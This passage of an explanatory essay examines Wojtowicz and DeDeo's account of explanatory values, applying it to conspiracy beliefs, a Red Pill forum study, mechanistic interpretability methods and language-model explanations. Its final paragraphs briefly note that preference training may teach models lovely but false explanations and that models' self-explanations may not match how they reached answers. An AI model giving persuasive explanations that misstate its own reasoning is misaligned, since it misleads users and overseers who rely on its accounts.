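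DeDeo suspects that communities of conspiracy theorists make an existing imbalance worse. People enjoy explaining things to one another, and someone with unusual explanatory values is no longer much fun to do this with. He says some followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, lose their friends partly for this reason. They then go online and find people who share both their beliefs and their standards for a good explanation.

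### Newcomers to an extremist forum

Perry and DeDeo (2021), in *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online*, studied one such community, a Reddit forum for a sexist ideology called the Red Pill. They collected about 3.1 million comments and 116,000 longer submissions, posted between 2012 and 2021. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, sorted the text into 100 topics, and they kept the 83 that had a clear subject. They then measured how strongly each pair of topics was linked:

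$$R_{ij} = \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\, p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the overall shares of the two topics, and $p_{ij}$ measures how much they appear in the same posts. A score of 1 means the topics appear together twice as much as they would by chance. The formula has the same form as co-explanation for two facts, but it measures what people write about together, which may differ from what they find convincing.

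The links divided the topics into five clusters. Perry and DeDeo classed self-help and pickup techniques as behavioural, because they tell men how to act. They classed status and neoreactionary politics as explanatory. The status cluster includes pseudo-scientific claims about evolution and male hierarchies, and the neoreactionary cluster includes claims that women cause civilisations to decline. Men's rights activism was a mixture of the two types.

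To see how people moved between these clusters, Perry and DeDeo selected 39,838 newcomers who had posted elsewhere on Reddit but never in a related group. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each user has an unobserved current interest. This interest determines how likely the user is to post on each topic, and it can change after every post. The model separated the newcomers into brief visitors (87%) and residents (13%), and the residents wrote 62% of the posts.

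Self-help was the most common starting point for residents, at 30%, but it accounted for only 14% of their activity. Status was the starting point for 12% and accounted for 32% of activity. Residents who began with self-help stayed for a median of 7.9 months. The median was 11.4 months for those who moved on to neoreactionary politics and 18.5 months for those who moved on to status. Perry and DeDeo conclude that practical advice attracts people and explanations keep them.

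These figures are observational, and people who stay longer have more time to switch. If that alone explained the longer stays, users who switched in the opposite direction should also have stayed much longer. But users who began with status stayed for a median of 14.0 months, and those who then moved to self-help stayed for 14.8. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since people who start with status may differ in other ways.

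Other figures in the study fit the conclusion less well. Users who posted mainly about pickup techniques stayed for a median of 11 months, longer than the 8.1 months for those who posted mainly about neoreactionary politics. And 27% of residents started with neoreactionary politics, almost as many as started with self-help. Long stays seem to be specific to the topic of status, and explanations of status may appeal to men who worry about their own. Perry and DeDeo connect the topic with a search for personal significance. They did not measure how much weight anyone gave to co-explanation or simplicity, so the study can't show that residents weighted these values unusually or came to do so on the forum.

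### Weights, facts or motives

Wojtowicz and DeDeo's best evidence for faulty weights is that different errors seem to occur in the same people. People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, and people prone to paranormal thinking are more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also cite an experiment in which making people see illusory correlations in stock returns increased their belief in conspiracy theories. A general taste for connections would explain all three findings.

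Distrust could explain belief in conspiracy theories just as well as unbalanced values could. Someone who thinks that governments usually lie will find many conspiracy theories plausible, even with balanced weights. Wojtowicz and DeDeo include trust in institutions in the contextual prior, so their formula can describe this person too. But it then describes a difference in beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken or may come from bad experiences with officials. Bayes' rule also can't by itself show that conspiracy theorists undervalue simplicity, because it doesn't fix how much weight simplicity should get.

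Psychologists also explain conspiracy beliefs by what people gain from them. *The Relationship between the Need for Closure and Coronavirus Fear* distinguishes the desires for certainty, for security and control, and for a good image of oneself or one's group. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* adds that a conspiracy theory can protect a cherished belief, such as that vaccines are harmful, by treating the evidence against it as part of the plot. The desire for certainty is close to Wojtowicz and DeDeo's account, since a unifying explanation makes the world seem more orderly. Protecting a cherished belief is different, because a person who does this may demand simplicity only from opponents, whereas a faulty weight on a value should affect every explanation the person considers, including those of neutral events.

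This gives a way to tell the possibilities apart. If the fault lies in the facts, correcting them should weaken the belief, and the person should be no more likely than others to adopt a similar theory. If it lies in the weights, a believer who gives up one theory should remain open to similar ones, and should also overrate connections in subjects nobody cares about, such as alien diseases. The findings on the Red Pill forum and the correlations between beliefs are compatible with either possibility.

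DeDeo told Carroll that the account does not predict which intervention would work. But he suggested that correcting someone's beliefs about McVeigh may not be enough, and that people may also need to get away from a community that rewards the wrong standards. In a Santa Fe Institute news release, he says that people stay honest through contact with others who have different ideas of a satisfying explanation.

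## What does the account offer to research on machine explanation?

The formula can score anything that assigns probabilities to observations, including a machine's predictions, but Wojtowicz and DeDeo don't think a score would be enough. At the end of the 2020 paper, they consider a black box, a system that predicts very well but whose workings are hidden, and say that we can't judge how parsimonious or unified it is. Opening it may not help, because the contents may be so unlike a human explanation that they hardly count as one. An explanation has to be intelligible before anyone can judge how good it is. They admit that their theory doesn't cover what makes an explanation intelligible, and they leave open how machines could explain as well as predict.

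DeDeo and Wojtowicz overstate one part of this. By their own definition, unification depends only on the probabilities an explanation assigns to combinations of outcomes. If a black-box weather model can simulate thousands of days, we can estimate how strongly it links rain in one town with wind in another without looking inside the model. Parsimony is harder to measure, since we can't count causes we can't see. But even if the model scored high on unification, we wouldn't know why it predicts rain, so the problem of intelligibility remains.

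An example in *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) shows what a prediction score can miss. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. But the table has no answer for a time that isn't in it, and only the formula represents how distance depends on time.

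Chen and colleagues don't cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo's 2020 paper, although one of them is Tania Lombrozo, whose alien-disease experiments the paper uses. They describe several ways for people to understand a machine, including having a mental model of its inner workings and being able to say what it would do if things were different. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's framework has no test of intelligibility, and either of these could serve as one.

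### Explanatory values in mechanistic interpretability

In AI research, the framework is most directly useful in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal causal mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) starts from a disagreement between two research teams over how networks learn to multiply the elements of a mathematical group, a task that includes working out the combined effect of two shuffles of a deck of cards. Each team gave a seemingly valid explanation of the same model, but the two mechanisms were incompatible. Without agreed standards, other researchers could only suspend judgement or follow their own taste.

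Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a list of explanatory virtues. They take descriptiveness, co-explanation, power, unification, precision and the prior from Wojtowicz and DeDeo, and they call the likelihood "accuracy". They add consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn, defining fruitfulness as success in predicting data that weren't available when the explanation was devised. They also take from Carl Hempel the idea that good explanations appeal to general laws.

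The physicist David Deutsch contributes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess and predict the same seasons. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, has no such spare parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase

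$$\log p(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. If $k$ is in bits and the prior halves with each extra bit, this is the log-posterior apart from a constant. In this form, Deutsch's criterion just weighs likelihood against simplicity. It also doesn't quite capture the fault in the myth. Replacing Demeter changes neither term, so the formula counts this against the myth only if every edit has to make the score worse.

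### How four methods compare

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the list to rate four methods. Clustering groups similar inputs or internal states and represents each group by a typical member. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Circuit analysis identifies the connected parts of a network that carry out a task. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a guarantee of how well the network performs, and a better explanation gives a stronger guarantee with less computation.

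| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Testable, with adjustable simplicity | Gives no causal mechanism and may predict new cases badly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate, testable, with some co-explanation | Easy to vary by adding more features |
| Circuits | Causal, testable, faithful to the network | Little unification, co-explanation or appeal to general laws |
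| Compact proofs | Accurate, simple, precise, causal | Nobody yet knows how to apply them to much larger networks |

Unification and co-explanation are neglected because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. Current methods don't rate an explanation more highly for showing that two related tasks use the same components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the induction head as an example of what researchers could look for. This component finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a likely next word. There is evidence that networks reuse these heads for many tasks, so one mechanism may explain several abilities.

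Several of the methods are meant to achieve simplicity, but it is on the neglected list because the field hasn't agreed on how to measure it. The usual measure for sparse autoencoders is the number of features active at once, which is a kind of parsimony. If one autoencoder describes a state with four features from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses three from a dictionary of a million, the second is more parsimonious. But the first is simpler if we measure concision by the number of bits needed to name the features. Picking out one feature takes about 10 bits in the smaller dictionary and about 20 in the larger, so the first description takes about 40 bits and the second about 60.

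Ayonrinde had earlier proposed judging autoencoders by description length. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this helps researchers choose the dictionary size and keeps features from splitting into ever narrower ones. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's distinction between parsimony and concision is useful here because the two measures lead to different choices in practice.

### From values to virtues

Wojtowicz and DeDeo mainly describe what people value in explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to say what researchers should value, and define a virtue as a reliable sign of truth. It is safe to count descriptiveness and co-explanation as virtues in this sense, since together they make up the log-likelihood. It is less safe to count power and unification, because Bayes' rule does not determine whether the prior should favour them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless give their highest ratings to methods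 that reward narrow, risky predictions. They refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a defence of many of the virtues as signs of truth, and otherwise hope that readers will agree.

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a reason specific to neural networks for expecting simple explanations. A network that handles new data well must have picked up regularities in its training data, so a compressed description of what it does should exist. But they acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. The true explanation of such a network may be long and disunified, and a strong preference for simplicity would then favour a false one.

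The companion paper also takes up intelligibility. Researchers can read every number in a network and still not understand it, and a compressed explanation need not help, just as a zip file is no easier to understand than the original document. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise, and they think mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless otherwise. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the conjecture is true, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo's question of what makes an explanation intelligible is still open.

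The choice of which facts about a network to explain also matters. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so any exact account of it, whether an elegant algorithm or a complete record of the network's arithmetic, predicts every output with a probability of 1. The outputs then have no co-explanation, as with the college where everyone had to take both courses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the complete record lacks co-explanation because it treats each input separately, but by their own formula the elegant algorithm would lack it too.

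Co-explanation becomes useful if the facts to be explained are the results of experiments on the network. For example, a network might have 100 attention heads and perform two tasks that each depend on one head. Researchers switch off a head at random, and both tasks fail. One explanation is that the tasks share a head. Another is that the head each task depends on was determined independently at random. Under either explanation, each failure has a probability of 1/100. But the probability that both tasks fail is 1/100 if they share a head and 1/10,000 if their heads are independent. The shared-head explanation therefore has about 6.6 bits of co-explanation, while the alternative has none.

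A further difficulty is in the formula for precision. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's version, we average the log-probability of the data over what the explanation itself predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precision in the same way in words, but their printed formula averages over the set of possible data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim E}[\log p(x \mid E)] \quad \text{(2020)} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}[\log p(x \mid E)] \quad \text{(2025)}$$

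DeDeo and Wojtowicz don't say how much weight each possible outcome should get. If all outcomes count equally, the ranking can reverse, as it does for the two explanations of the student's courses.

| | Precision, 2020 | Precision, 2025 with equal weights | Unification, 2020 | Unification, 2025 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (separate interests) | −1.44 | −2.64 | 0 | 0 |
| B (linguistics major) | −1.10 | −3.08 | 0.35 | −0.44 |

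B makes the narrower predictions, yet the 2025 formula gives it the lower precision, and its unification becomes negative. The formula would give the highest precision to the vaguest explanation available, one that treated all four combinations of courses as equally likely. Weighting the outcomes by how often they really occur would avoid this, but precision would then measure the explanation's likely accuracy. Judging that requires knowing something about the data, so precision would no longer be a theoretical value. The formula is probably a slip, and the ratings don't use it. But it would mislead anyone who programmed it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi supply the formulas so that different researchers can compute the virtues in the same way.

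The names of the explanatory values also cause some confusion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate unification with Kuhn's scope, whereas DeDeo thinks it is closer to Kuhn's fruitfulness. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) notes that philosophers use "unification" for different things, so a low score for unification needs to come with a definition of the term.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use judgement to sort each method into one of three levels, based on written descriptions such as whether it "partially" takes a virtue into account. They say these descriptions make the ratings reproducible, but they don't report whether independent raters would agree. They also have some stake in the results, since Ayonrinde developed the description-length version of sparse autoencoders and Jaburi works on compact proofs. Researchers can use the framework's vocabulary to discuss the two incompatible explanations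 Ayonrinde and Jaburi started with, but it hasn't yet settled that dispute, since they rate methods and never score the two explanations.

### Language models as explainers

Language models can also produce explanations, and researchers have begun to test whether these are simple. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) wrote puzzles about invented categories. Each puzzle gives the model an incomplete hierarchy and some observations, and the model has to supply the missing facts that would explain them. In a version with real animals, the best answer has three hypotheses, including that all rodents are mammals. A worse answer has separate hypotheses that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, plus an unnecessary rule about cats.

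Both answers explain every observation, so Sun and Saparov also score how often each answer uses its hypotheses. They count how many times the hypotheses appear in the proofs of the observations and divide by the number of hypotheses. The best answer has 9 uses for 3 hypotheses, an average of 3, and the worse one has 10 uses for 5, an average of 2. The worse answer's score is the ratio of these averages, 2/3 or 0.67. Answers score higher when they have few hypotheses and reuse them, so the measure combines parsimony with something like the sharing that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want from explanations of networks. It isn't unification in Wojtowicz and DeDeo's sense, which depends on probabilities.

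Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, with 100 puzzles in each condition. On the easiest puzzles, which had one missing fact and the shallowest hierarchy, every model found the exact answer more than 80% of the time. Performance fell as the hierarchies grew deeper and more facts were missing. The models often gave hypotheses that explained everything but weren't the simplest.

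This doesn't show that the models prefer complicated explanations, because they had to come up with hypotheses themselves, and a model that would choose the simpler of two answers may still fail to think of it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo distinguish generating explanations from selecting among them, and Lombrozo's students only had to select. *BiasScope* (2026), which studies language models as judges of other models' answers, is closer to selection. Its list of possible biases includes favouring complex solutions over simpler ones that work equally well, and favouring detail that doesn't make an answer more correct.

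Galitsky (2026), in *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, worries about the opposite fault, that models accept overly easy explanations. For example, a model may say that walking in cold water causes gout attacks because cold makes uric acid crystallise. This explanation is short and plausible, but Galitsky says the real causes are more complicated. Both worries can be right if a model tends to give long answers with few causes. How much an explanation says is separate from how many causes it has, as it was for Lim and Oppenheimer's participants.

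Galitsky scores explanations by description length. The best hypothesis $H$ for an observation $O$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(O \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and $L(O \mid H)$ is the number needed to state the observation given the hypothesis. If the code lengths are negative log-probabilities, this is Bayes' rule again with the sign reversed. Galitsky takes it from an existing principle, called minimum description length, and doesn't cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo. The formula also doesn't separate descriptiveness from co-explanation. The closest thing in it is "coherence", which measures how much a hypothesis and an observation tell us about each other, not how strongly the observations go together.

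Galitsky built a system on this idea to detect unsupported explanations. It also looks for rival explanations and rejects the original if it rates a rival as better. This search for rivals seems to help. Across four datasets, the full system averaged 0.86 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.80 without the rivals and 0.71 for a version that used only information gain.

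The system does less well on its main target, explanations that are easy but wrong. It scored 52.4 out of 100 on these, against 52.6 for an existing method that has a model check its own answer with further questions. This may be because Galitsky estimates description lengths from how often phrases appear in web searches. A popular myth about gout appears often, so it looks simple and probable, while an accurate medical explanation may look complex because few pages mention it. Galitsky acknowledges this bias.

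Another method is to ask a language model for the probabilities directly. *PromptNCE* (2026) tests this for pointwise mutual information, which has the same mathematical form as co-explanation for two facts. But it scores how informative two pieces of text are about each other, without assuming any particular explanation. To measure co-explanation, researchers would have to ask how probable each fact is, and how probable the facts are together, if a given explanation is true. The result would still depend on the model giving reasonable probabilities.

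Scores of this kind matter because people's approval is a poor guide. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Lipton's distinction between lovely and likely explanations to language models. Developers train the models to write text that people find compelling, so the models may learn to give simple, unifying explanations that are false. If people give some values too much weight, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo think, training on their preferences could teach the models to do the same.

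*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, reports that models' explanations of their own answers seem more plausible than explanations from other methods but aren't guaranteed to describe how the model reached the answer. A model could give a true and well-balanced explanation of a patient's symptoms after reaching the diagnosis in some other way. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the stated reasons with the workings inside the network, because scoring the explanation against the patient's symptoms wouldn't reveal the difference.
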